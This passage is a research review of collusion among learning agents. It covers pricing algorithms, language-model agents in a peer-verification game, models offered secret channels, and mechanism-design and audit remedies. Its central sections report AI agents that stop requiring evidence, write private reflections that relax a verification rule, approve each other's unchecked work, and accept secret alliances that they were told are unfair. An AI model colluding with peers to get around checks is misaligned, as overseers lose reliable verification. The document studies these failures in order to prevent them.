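Calvano and colleagues stress that high prices alone do not prove collusion, because algorithms may also charge them when they have failed to learn what is profitable. In a 2008 experiment they cite, Q-learners raised prices by restricting output. The effect was even larger when the learners had no memory and ignored the future, although such learners can't punish anyone.

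Hartline finds both explanations in later research. Some algorithms learned strategies similar to tit-for-tat, while others made statistical mistakes because they treated a changing market as a fixed one. In one study he reviews, Q-learners without memory reached competitive prices when they could see what every price would have earned, but charged more when they saw only the profit from the price they had chosen. A learner that sees only its own profit may avoid a low price because it did badly when the rival's price was also low. High prices from either cause fail Hartline's own test of competitive behaviour, which is low swap regret.

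### Whether the algorithms really punish price cuts

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), the newest reply to Calvano and colleagues, supports their observations but disputes their explanation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market and then switched learning off. When they forced one algorithm to cut its price for a period, its rival also cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier prices. In 92% of pairs, the cut lost money overall.

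However, the rivals reacted to a price rise in much the same way. In 960 pairs, the other algorithm cut its own price in response, and then prices recovered. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same levels from every possible starting point, so they would have recovered from any disturbance. Trained pairs returned to their earlier prices 99% of the time. Even pairs with random tables did so 70% of the time, although they took nearly three times as long.

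The algorithms also left better options untried. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each algorithm's best possible plan against its own partner and found that following it would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until their behaviour stabilised, as in the original experiment, the gain was still 10.4%. The partner's reaction makes a single price cut unprofitable, but a longer plan that anticipates the reaction would be profitable. Prices therefore stay high partly because the algorithms have stopped exploring.

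Their most telling test paired algorithms from separate training runs. Average prices had been 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and they fell to 13% because the algorithms had learned strategies that worked only with a particular partner. Calvano and colleagues had also exchanged partners, but they let the algorithms keep learning. Profits first fell sharply, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

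*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) points out that Q-learning is too slow for firms to train in a live market and recommends self-play to get strategies that work against many opponents. In the market that Calvano and colleagues designed, co-training had the opposite result.

Another objection to the original result is that convergence took about a million periods, or 114 years at one price change per hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, a neural-network method that updates its estimates for many prices at once. Over 100 runs of about 50,000 periods each, or six years of hourly changes, profits reached about 30% of the way from competitive to monopoly levels on average. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in only 36% of tests. It was profitable in the rest, but usually by just hundredths of a percent.

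Frick also tried PPO, the method that trained the language models in the ShapeLLM experiments. It passed 80% of the possible profit gain in about 5,000 periods, but it did so by always charging high prices, without punishing price cuts, so a firm could easily have exploited it by undercutting its prices.

These explanations are hard to tell apart using data from real markets. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station did. Collusion would produce this pattern, but the data don't show what the algorithms had learned.

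None of this is strong evidence that one pricing algorithm manipulates another's learning. Each algorithm's prices affect the profits the other learns from, but the apparent punishment also occurs with learning switched off. The algorithms also give little weight to the distant future. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, profit 60 periods ahead counts less than 5% as much as profit now, while the algorithms' habits take hundreds of thousands of periods to form.

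### Two agents that stop checking each other's work

Language models can learn to collude much faster, and without any change to their parameters. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) showed this with a game that Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, describe and reuse. Two agents work together for ten episodes and remember everything that happened in earlier ones. An episode goes like this:

1. Each agent solves its own task, such as analysing code or extracting records, and its tools keep a complete log of what it did.
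2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages of up to 200 characters each.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. It may accept only if it has received the complete log.
4. Both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was actually correct, and learn which verdicts were wrong.
5. Each agent writes a private reflection, which stays in its memory.

The logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but the messages can hold only about 1,000. The agents therefore never receive a complete log, and the rule requires them to reject each other's work. Yet in 93.6% of runs across ten models, both agents accepted each other's work in at least one episode.

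If a peer's work is correct with probability p, accepting it without evidence earns an average of 10p points, and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). In this game p is about 0.87, so accepting earns about 8.7 points and rejecting earns about 1.3. An agent that follows the rule and rejects work without evidence also learns, in most episodes, that its verdict was wrong.

Luo and colleagues then ask whether a penalty for accepting bad work would solve the problem. Let a correct verdict earn 1 point and a wrong one lose 1 point, with an extra penalty λ for accepting work that is faulty. The average rewards are:

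$$\text{accept: } p - (1-p)(1+\lambda) \qquad\qquad \text{reject: } (1-p) - p$$

Accepting earns more whenever 2p is greater than (1 − p)(2 + λ). Rejecting therefore becomes the better choice only if

$$\lambda > \frac{4p - 2}{1 - p}$$

The necessary penalty rises steeply as the agents get better at their tasks:

| Share of the peer's work that is correct | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 75% | 4 |
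| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

A penalty that works today could thus fail when the model next improves. But the arithmetic does not fully determine what models do. On ten of the task sequences, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91.5% of its tasks and colluded in 82% of episodes, while Gemma 4 31B solved 86% and colluded in 14%.

The agents' private reflections suggest how they abandon the rule. Of 100 agents running on the model Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Agents that were still rejecting such work accepted it in the next episode 63.8% of the time after a reflection that relaxed the rule, compared with 11.4% after other reflections. Neither agent has to propose a deal, because each can reach the same conclusion from its own record.

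### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested what keeps the habit going. He used a version of the game in which agents look for bugs in Python functions, and saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted without evidence twice. He then restarted the same history under different conditions, with 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

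| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unsupported acceptance costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message explaining it | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and both memories are blank | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a 10-point penalty, an unsupported acceptance earns 0 or −10, while a rejection earns 0 or 10. Rejecting can't do worse, but surprisingly, most pairs kept accepting. They had only four episodes to adjust, and without the message they had to work out why their rewards had fallen. Still, the reward explains how the habit starts better than why it lasts.

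Replacing one of the agents had a different effect here than with pricing algorithms. After the rewards stopped, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, in the order of the table, although its new partner never did. When rewards continued, the new partner soon learned to accept it as well. With two of the models, collusion returned faster than it developed between two fresh agents. It re-formed within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, against 2 of 15 for fresh pairs, and in 13 of 15 with Gemini, against 4 of 15. These agents had learned to treat a summary as good enough evidence, which applies to any partner, whereas pricing algorithms learn responses to one partner's prices.

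The habit almost disappeared when Cahyono removed its cause, the limit on sending complete logs. He told the agents they could now send complete logs, then gave one of them faulty work. The other accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. Having no limit helped less in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, where untrained agents that could send complete logs from the start still accepted work without one in 47.5% of verdicts, or 35.0% when the researchers ignored differences in formatting.

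### Training agents to insist on evidence

Luo and colleagues developed PROVE to train this behaviour out of the model. Training on the game's own reward would only strengthen it, since that reward favours accepting. PROVE leaves the game and its feedback as they are, but updates the model with a different reward, which depends on whether the complete log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
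| **Complete log arrived, work is correct** | +1 | −1 |
| **Complete log arrived, work is faulty** | −1 | +1 |
| **Complete log did not arrive** | −1 | 0 |

An agent that doesn't receive the log does better by rejecting its peer's work, however often the peer is right, so nobody has to keep adjusting a penalty. A correct verdict made with the log earns more than rejecting unseen work. A simple text comparison checks whether the log arrived, so the training doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

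PROVE also rewards each of an agent's outputs separately. A verdict gets the reward in the table. A message gets the average reward of both agents' verdicts, because it can supply evidence the other agent needs. A reflection gets the reward of the agent's next verdict. Work on the agent's own task earns 1 point if the answer is correct and loses 1 if it isn't.

Suppose the model plays the same six episodes four times. In one run an agent accepts without evidence once, and in each of the others it does so three times. If training gave each run a single score, the run with one such acceptance would score best, and training would reinforce everything in it, including that acceptance. PROVE instead compares each verdict only with the verdicts at the same point in the other runs, so if the agent rejected there in another run, training discourages the acceptance.

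The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 six-episode games, changing only a small set of added parameters. They then tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. After training, both agents accepted without the log in 1.0% of episodes, down from 65.0%. Task success went from 87.0% to 86.5%, a change well within the margin of error. In a shorter comparison, leaving out the reward for the agent's own task reduced task success from 86.7% to 80.8% and left three times as much collusion.

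The trained agents still received the feedback that had misled the untrained agents. They learned 164 times that a rejection had been wrong, compared with 50 times for the untrained agents, because they rejected more often. After such feedback, they wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule 32% of the time, down from 78%. When they did, they accepted without evidence in the next episode 9% of the time, down from 72%.

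A trained agent also rarely colluded when paired with the original, untrained model. It accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent with the same kind of partner. It had little influence on its partner, which still accepted 69.0% of the time. Collusion remained rare when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit to 100 or 400 characters.

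PROVE made the agents much better at following the rule, but only slightly better at finding errors. The share of faulty work they rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4%. Most of this increase comes from games in which the log could not arrive, where an agent that follows the rule rejects everything. In games where the log could be sent, judging from the published figures, the agents rejected 8 of 26 faulty pieces of work before training and 13 of 28 afterwards.

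Luo and colleagues tested only one game, with two agents and one kind of rule. Their method needs an automatic check that the evidence arrived, so it doesn't yet cover reviews in which someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. The untrained peer also wasn't trying to break the trained agent's habit, and the experiments didn't include a peer trained against the frozen agent. Such a peer might find messages that persuade the agent to accept, or might send a forged log, which the reviewer has no original to compare with.

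### Collusion without any learning

Some models show signs of collusion before any training or feedback could have taught it. In the COLOSSEUM audit, Nakamura and colleagues gave teams of agents a shared job, such as dividing up software tasks, and let two of the agents talk in private without suggesting that they collude. Across 19 models, the private channel raised the pair's score for collusive talk by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5. It did not reliably make the pair better off than the rest of the team, so the agents' talk changed more clearly than their actions. The study also can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another channel.

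Zeng and Rudzicz offered models a secret advantage in two competitive games and told them it was unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted both a private channel and secret strategic hints at least 98% of the time. The two that refused, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often accepted when the researchers described the same tools neutrally. The models may have accepted largely because they were following the game's instructions. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, although most models kept accepting.

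These results make it less likely that the discovery condition would prevent collusion in co-training, although they don't show how agents influence each other's training. A pricing algorithm has to find a profitable pattern by trial and error, but many language models will accept a secret alliance the first time someone offers one.

### Whether mutual approval manipulates a partner's learning

In the peer-verification game, each acceptance also affects what the other agent learns. When agent A accepts correct work from B, both agents receive 10 points. If B accepted A's correct work in the same episode, B's memory links its own acceptance with 20 points instead of 10. A also benefits if B keeps accepting, since both agents earn points from B's correct verdicts. The access and stake conditions therefore hold.

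But A would have a reason to accept even if it could not influence B. If B always rejects, A still earns an average of 8.7 points from its own verdict by accepting, compared with 1.3 by rejecting. The experiments also suggest that agents accept without needing to influence their partner. Untrained agents accepted almost as often beside a PROVE agent that rarely accepted in return, and Cahyono's colluding agents kept accepting beside newcomers that never did. Mutual approval in this game is therefore collusion, but mostly not manipulation of a partner's learning.

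The partner does have some effect. After rewards stopped, Cahyono's GPT-6-Luna agents accepted 73% of the time with a new partner and 88% with their old one. For Gemini agents, the rates were 56% and 100%. Two PROVE agents colluded in one episode of the ten-episode test, and one of them had written that it might accept its peer's work if the peer accepted its own.

A different reward could turn this kind of exchange into manipulation. Suppose a developer trained two agents and rewarded each one only when the other approved its work. An agent would then earn nothing directly by approving its partner's work. Training could reinforce this leniency only if it led the partner to approve the agent's work in return, for instance because the partner had learned to approve the work of agents that approved its own. Unlike the agents in the peer-verification game, an agent trained this way would gain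 from leniency only while it affected its partner's behaviour.

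## Changing the rules so that manipulation does not pay

In the last example, an agent earns more reward by being lenient towards a partner, so a designer could solve the problem by choosing a different reward. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to choose rules, rewards and payments so that self-interested participants do best by behaving as the designer wants. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, lists mechanisms for language models and AI agents among the field's newest topics.

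Each remedy from the earlier sections targets one of the four conditions. A data gate limits access by keeping broken tasks out of the partner's training. Context swapping removes the stake, because another learner benefits from the changed environment. A guide model and PROVE also reduce the stake, by withholding reward from convoluted theorems and from approvals without evidence. Rewarding each step only for its immediate result removes credit. Discovery is the hardest condition to remove, since language models may already have learned the relevant tricks from their training text. Most of the remedies below target the stake.

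### Rivals who train a shared model

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each computes an update from its own data, and a server averages the updates and sends back the result. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where the participants are competitors, and each wants an accurate model for itself and inaccurate models for its rivals.

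In the simplest version, every participant wants to estimate the same average. Suppose ten participants each find an average of 5 in their own data, but one of them adds 3 and sends 8. The server's average rises from 5 to 5.3. The sender knows its false report added 0.3, so it subtracts that and recovers 5. Its rivals are left with an error of 0.3, or a squared error of 0.09. If the sender chooses at random whether to add or subtract 3, its rivals can't learn to correct for it. In general, noise of size α from one of N participants adds α²/N² to every rival's expected squared error and nothing to the sender's.

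A participant's reward in this game is the average squared error of its rivals minus λ times its own squared error. Noise of size 3 therefore raises the sender's reward by 0.09 without increasing its own error, and more noise raises the reward further. Participants can defend themselves by relying more on their own data. But Dorner and colleagues proved that the game has no equilibrium with a finite amount of noise, because anyone who uses the shared average at all gives rivals a reason to distort it more.

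If something limits the noise to 3, all ten participants add that much. Suppose each participant's own data gives an expected squared error of 1. Sharing honest reports would cut this to 0.10, but when everyone adds noise and gives the shared average less weight, it falls only to 0.53. As in mutual defection, each participant is worse off than if all had been honest.

### Payments that make noise unprofitable

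Dorner and colleagues add a payment for sending a message far from the average. If $m_i$ is participant i's message and $\bar m$ is the average message, participant i pays:

$$C\,\|m_i - \bar m\|^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} C\,\|m_j - \bar m\|^2$$

The first term is its penalty, and the second is its share of everyone else's penalties. In the example, the sender's message of 8 is 2.7 away from the average, so its penalty is 7.29C. Each of the nine rivals' messages is 0.3 away, which gives a penalty of 0.09C, and the sender receives a ninth of each. The sender's net penalty is therefore 7.2C, and its gain from the noise is 0.09, so adding noise is not worthwhile if C is above 1/80. The gain and the net penalty both grow with the square of the noise, so the same C works for noise of any size.

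When everyone is honest, every message has the same expected distance from the average, so each participant can expect to receive as much as it pays. The payments add up to zero in every round, so the server never profits from them. With ten participants, joining is better than working alone for anyone whose λ is above about 0.12.

With these payments, a participant can still damage its rivals' models, but it loses more than it gains by doing so. Between firms, this requires something like money that everyone values on the same scale as accuracy. The idea is easier to apply to co-trained agents because the developer can subtract the payment from an agent's reward. The penalty is also immediate, so even a naive learner can learn from it.

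However, the method can't work with only two participants. Their messages are always equally far from the average, so the two penalties cancel out no matter which one lied. It therefore can't be used in most of the experiments described so far, which involve pairs of agents.

Participants who coordinate can also defeat it. Suppose several of the ten send the same noise and tell each other what it is, so that each can subtract all of it. Together they shift the average further, and each message lies closer to the shifted average. The formulas then give the following thresholds:

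| Participants who coordinate | C needed to make the noise unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 or more | No value is enough |

If more than half of the participants coordinate, the honest ones end up paying the dishonest ones. Dorner and colleagues expect the method to resist small coalitions but not large ones. The table suggests that resisting even a coalition of two requires a C more than five times the minimum.

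Raising C can also expose honest participants with unusual data to large payments through bad luck. They may then decide not to take part, even though their data would be especially useful. The same rule could penalise a co-trained agent just for having a different role from the others.

### A version without payments, and the experiments

If payments are impossible, the server can add noise to the average it sends back to a participant, adding more when the participant's messages look more suspicious. Dorner and colleagues originally claimed that this also makes honesty an equilibrium, but they later found a missing assumption while using a language model to formalise the results in Lean. Without it, a participant can ignore the server's reply, so the noise doesn't hurt it and it can distort its messages without limit.

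The corrected result holds only if something stops participants from relying too heavily on their own data. In the example with ten participants, if λ is 1, a C of 0.1 allows them to give their own data up to 66% of the weight, and a C of 1 allows up to 92%. But the server's noise also affects honest participants, raising their expected squared error from 0.10 to 0.18 when C is 0.1 and to 0.55 when C is 1.

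The researchers tested the version with payments on two neural networks. One learned to recognise handwritten characters, and each writer counted as a participant. At each of 10,650 steps, three randomly chosen writers sent updates. A third of the writers added noise to their updates, and their reward was the final model's loss minus their payments. Noise of size 9 raised the loss by 0.042, but a C of 0.00005 was enough to make adding it unprofitable. When everyone was honest, 90% of writers paid less than 0.006 on average, even with C four times as high.

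The other network, which classified the sentiment of Twitter posts, was more sensitive to noise. Noise of size 5 raised its loss by 0.079, so the payments had to be larger. At the highest C tested, 90% of honest participants paid less than 0.034.

Taking the median of the updates instead of the mean is a common defence against bad updates. It helped in the handwriting experiment, but participants could do as much damage as before by adding more noise. The payments still worked when the researchers combined them with the median.

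These results extend the theory to neural networks. The proof for repeated updates assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks, and that participants fix their noise levels in advance. But in these experiments the researchers set the noise levels themselves, so no agent had a chance to learn a way around the payments.

### Scoring reports by what they reveal about other reports

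The payments above draw on peer prediction, a method for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check them. It scores each report by how well it helps predict what others report.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used this idea to train language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing another's. The model whose answer the expert saw receives:

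$$\log \Pr(\text{other answer} \mid \text{this answer}) - \log \Pr(\text{other answer})$$

If an answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, the model that wrote it scores 0.92. An answer that leaves the estimate unchanged scores 0, and one that lowers it to 0.1 scores −0.69. When all the models share the same prior beliefs, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher score. Like Dorner and colleagues' payments, this scoring rule removes the incentive to report falsely, provided the others are honest.

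The researchers first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model 50 times larger than the expert to judge the answers directly worked less well.

The expert seems to work best when it is much weaker than the models it scores. A strong expert can often predict an answer by itself, so seeing another answer improves its prediction less. In one comparison, scores from a seven-billion-parameter expert were negatively correlated with correctness. The method also worked better in mathematics and science than in the humanities, where its scores were almost unrelated to accuracy.

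Coordination is again the main weakness. In a test with four participants and a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honesty was still the better choice overall for an individual participant. Qiu and colleagues consider protection against collusion an open problem, and their theorems cover only participants who deceive alone.

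A simpler reward for agreement would be even easier to game, since two judges can agree every time by approving everything. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, avoid this by counting how often each combination of verdicts occurs. Suppose two judges assess ten answers:

| | Second judge says correct | Second judge says wrong |
|---|---|---|
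| **First judge says correct** | 5 | 1 |
| **First judge says wrong** | 1 | 3 |

The method calculates the determinant of this table, 5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 14. It does the same for a second batch of answers and multiplies the two results. If the second batch has the same counts, each judge scores 196. If both judges approve everything, three of the four cells are empty, so each judge scores 0.

But a judge who reverses every verdict also scores 196, because both determinants become −14. The formula rewards informative verdicts, whether or not they are truthful. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that judges start out truthful and stay close to that behavior. Their method improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over earlier methods, but it did not change the models' parameters, so the experiments do not test whether it would still work under long training.

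### Whether language models respond to incentives

All of these mechanisms depend on agents behaving differently when the rewards change. Malenfant (2026) tested this in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* with a game in which an agent can either earn a local reward of 0.35 or accept a penalty to discover a hidden danger that threatens its partner. If the agent discovers the danger, the team succeeds and earns 1 point. When the penalty is 0.10, the agent does better by searching only if it receives more than 45% of the team's reward.

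GPT-5.6 Sol followed this calculation closely. It never searched when its share was just below the threshold and always did when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched close to the threshold, but it still searched in 46% of all the cases where searching would reduce its reward. Claude Fable 5 did so in 98% of them. Both Claude models understood the payoffs, and they sometimes wrote that they were putting the partner's safety first. Payments may therefore work well on some models and hardly change the behaviour of others, at least before further training.

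Malenfant also automatically rewrote a model's instructions to raise the team's score. With Muse Spark 1.1, success rose from 22% to 100%, while searching fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the game, in which the option that looked most valuable was always the dangerous one. When the pattern changed, success fell to 12.5% in one version and zero in another.

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, replays the same case with and without the search, and with the danger in different places. It rewards the search only for the difference it makes, so an agent can't earn the reward through a lucky pattern or a partner's work. Malenfant used the method to improve instructions rather than parameters. The resulting instructions kept working when the pattern changed, although smaller models often failed to use the information they received. The method needs a simulator in which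 the designer can change the hidden facts.

### Paying learners to reach a better equilibrium

Payments can also help learners settle on a better outcome. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator that watches a repeated game and pays the players. A player gets a small bonus whenever it plays its part in the chosen equilibrium, and a large one if it does so while another player does not.

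In the stag hunt from the ShapeLLM experiments, suppose the mediator pays 0.4 points for hunting stag, plus another 4 if the partner hunts hare:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player hunts stag** | 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 | 0 + 4.4 = 4.4 |
| **Player hunts hare** | 3 | 1 |

Hunting stag is now better whatever the partner does, so both players learn it. After that, the mediator pays only the small bonus. In longer games it can make the bonus smaller, so the average payment per round shrinks towards zero. Ignoring constants that depend on the game, the average is about 0.1 over 10,000 rounds and 0.01 over 100 million. The total still grows, and Zhang, Farina and colleagues proved that no fixed total budget is enough for every length of game. Once the money runs out, players can return to the worse equilibrium.

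These payments reduce one agent's influence over another's learning. Without them, an agent could teach its partner to hunt hare by hunting hare itself. The payments make the partner's best choice the same whatever the agent does.

The mediator has to know the players' payoffs and an upper bound on their regret. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar proved that a strategic player without such knowledge can't always steer a learner. A developer who writes the reward function already knows the payoffs, but a bound on regret is harder to get for neural networks. In games with several moves, a mediator that sees only the moves actually played may need to offer larger payments as the game gets longer.

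The mediator can steer players at low cost only towards an outcome that is already an equilibrium. To make cooperation the better choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator would have to pay each player more than the 1 point gained by defecting, and keep paying it in every round.

### A designer that is itself a shaper

A developer can train an agent to find a payment rule instead of working one out by hand. In *The Good Shepherd* (2022), Balaguer, Köster and colleagues trained such an agent, the designer, with two nested loops, which is essentially how a shaper is trained. In the inner loop, the participants learn while the designer's policy stays fixed. In the outer loop, the designer updates its policy to raise its total return over the participants' whole learning run.

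The researchers first had the designer maximise its own return in 12 two-player games, each lasting 50 of the participant's updates. The designer matched the best of several well-known strategies in 11 of the games and clearly beat all of those strategies in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers report only the designer's return, so the results do not show how its success affected the participant.

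They then changed the designer's goal to maximizing the participants' average welfare. Four participants each decided how many of their points to put into a common pool, which grew by 60% before the designer divided it among them. If the designer divides the pool equally, a participant gets back only 0.4 of each point it invests, so each participant earns more by investing nothing. The designer learned a way of dividing the pool that outperformed four standard rules.

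The result carried over to people. In an experiment with 236 groups of four, the trained designer again did better than the standard rules. However, so many people dropped out that the researchers had to remove 39% of the responses, so the evidence is weaker than one would expect from that many groups.

Such a designer serves whomever its objective favours. The designer meets all four conditions by construction: its rules affect what participants learn, it gains from the result, its return covers their whole learning run, and its training searches for rules that raise that return. If its reward differs slightly from what the developer wants, it has the means and the incentive to manipulate every participant at once. Even a reward for average welfare could favour a rule that sacrifices one participant to benefit the rest.

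A developer can limit this power by freezing the rules before participants start learning, as Balaguer and colleagues did, and by checking each participant's results separately. Requiring payments to add up to zero, as in Dorner and colleagues' method, stops the designer from profiting from penalties. Outsiders may also be able to check the rules, since *DIML* (2026) presents a method that reconstructs an unknown mechanism from the actions of agents learning under it. This can reveal what the rules are, but someone still has to decide whether they are acceptable, which the designer's own reward doesn't show.

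### Auditing agents by their regret

Another approach is to audit how each agent behaved, without changing the rewards. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed such an audit for pricing algorithms. A seller passes if its swap regret is low. Sellers can meet this standard whatever their rivals do, and they don't have to reveal their code. The researchers argue that it is hard to tell from a neural network's code how it will behave, and that software can behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's emissions software did.

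The audit has to estimate what a seller would have earned at prices it did not charge, so the algorithm records the probability of each price along with the price it charged and its sales. If the algorithm charges a certain price 5% of the time, the audit multiplies the profit from those rounds by 20 and counts all other rounds as zero. Over many rounds, the average approaches what the seller would have earned by always charging that price.

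This can take an enormous amount of data. Hartline gives the number of rounds that is enough for a reliable test, up to a constant factor:

$$n = O\left(\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\alpha\,\bar r}\right)^2 \log\frac{k}{\delta}\right)$$

Here k is the number of prices, $\bar p$ the highest price, α the lowest probability of trying any price, $\bar r$ the allowed regret and δ the chance of error. With ten prices up to 1, each tried at least 1% of the time, an allowed regret of 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about two billion rounds before multiplying by the constant.

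*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that a seller try every price. For prices the seller never charged, the audit assumes the highest regret that the data allow. The paper also shows that a test of ordinary regret would be too weak. It constructs a market in which one seller manipulates another into charging high prices for a constant share of the rounds, and both sellers gain while having almost no ordinary regret.

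Sellers can pass even the stronger test while charging high prices, because an auditor usually doesn't know their costs, and a high price can look competitive if costs might be high. In a simulation, Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices failed the test when the auditor knew the likely costs fairly precisely, but passed when the auditor allowed for much higher costs. The audit also covers only one run, so a pass doesn't guarantee that the same algorithm will behave well next time.

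A developer of co-trained agents would have some advantages over a market regulator. The developer knows the rewards, which closes the loophole about costs, and can often rerun a situation to see what another action would have earned. But the audit needs a short list of actions to compare, which is easy to provide for a checker that accepts or rejects work and much harder for a model that writes whole pages. The developer would also have to record action probabilities throughout training, because an audit of the final model would miss any sacrifices a shaper made early on.

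The audit would flag the wrong agent in the final prisoner's dilemma games between the ShapeLLM shaper and its partner. A player loses 1 point in the current round by cooperating, so its regret equals its rate of cooperation, which was about 1 for the partner and about 0.03 for the shaper. The audit would usefully reveal that someone was exploiting the partner, but it would clear the shaper.

It would also miss the collusion among agents that approve each other's work without evidence. Regret measures how well an agent pursues its reward, but here the reward itself was the problem because accepting unseen work earned far more than rejecting it. The agents that broke the rule therefore had little regret.

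Keeping every agent's swap regret low during training would leave agents less to gain from manipulation, but a shaper could still benefit by leading its partner to the Stackelberg outcome.

### What a designer gives up by blocking influence

A designer could prevent agents from steering each other by freezing partners, counting rewards over a shorter horizon or constantly changing the pairings. But these rules would also prevent agents from teaching each other to cooperate. A regret audit would also count against cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, because it doesn't account for how the partner would retaliate for defecting.

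The designer can recover some of that cooperation in other ways. Rewarding both agents for their combined score makes cooperation worthwhile without any shaping, but it becomes harder to tell which agent earned the reward. Payments can also make cooperation worthwhile, but they have to continue. Reciprocity needs no outside payment, but it requires agents to have some influence over what their partners learn.

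Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains models on people's judgements, so people have a reason to misreport their preferences if doing so moves the model closer to what they want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods that remove this incentive, but notes a trade-off between removing it and the quality of the final model.

It therefore makes sense to treat influence over behaviour differently from influence over scores. An agent that changes how its partner plays may be exploiting it or teaching it to cooperate, and a ban would stop both. Distorting a partner's reported performance has no such benefit, so a designer loses little by blocking it completely. But it is hard to find something to check the score against. Lean can check a proof, and a text comparison can check that a log arrived, but neither can be used to tell whether an essay is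 wise or a research plan is promising. Peer prediction can use other agents' reports in place of some of this missing evidence, but agents trained together are the most likely to learn the same mistakes or to coordinate.
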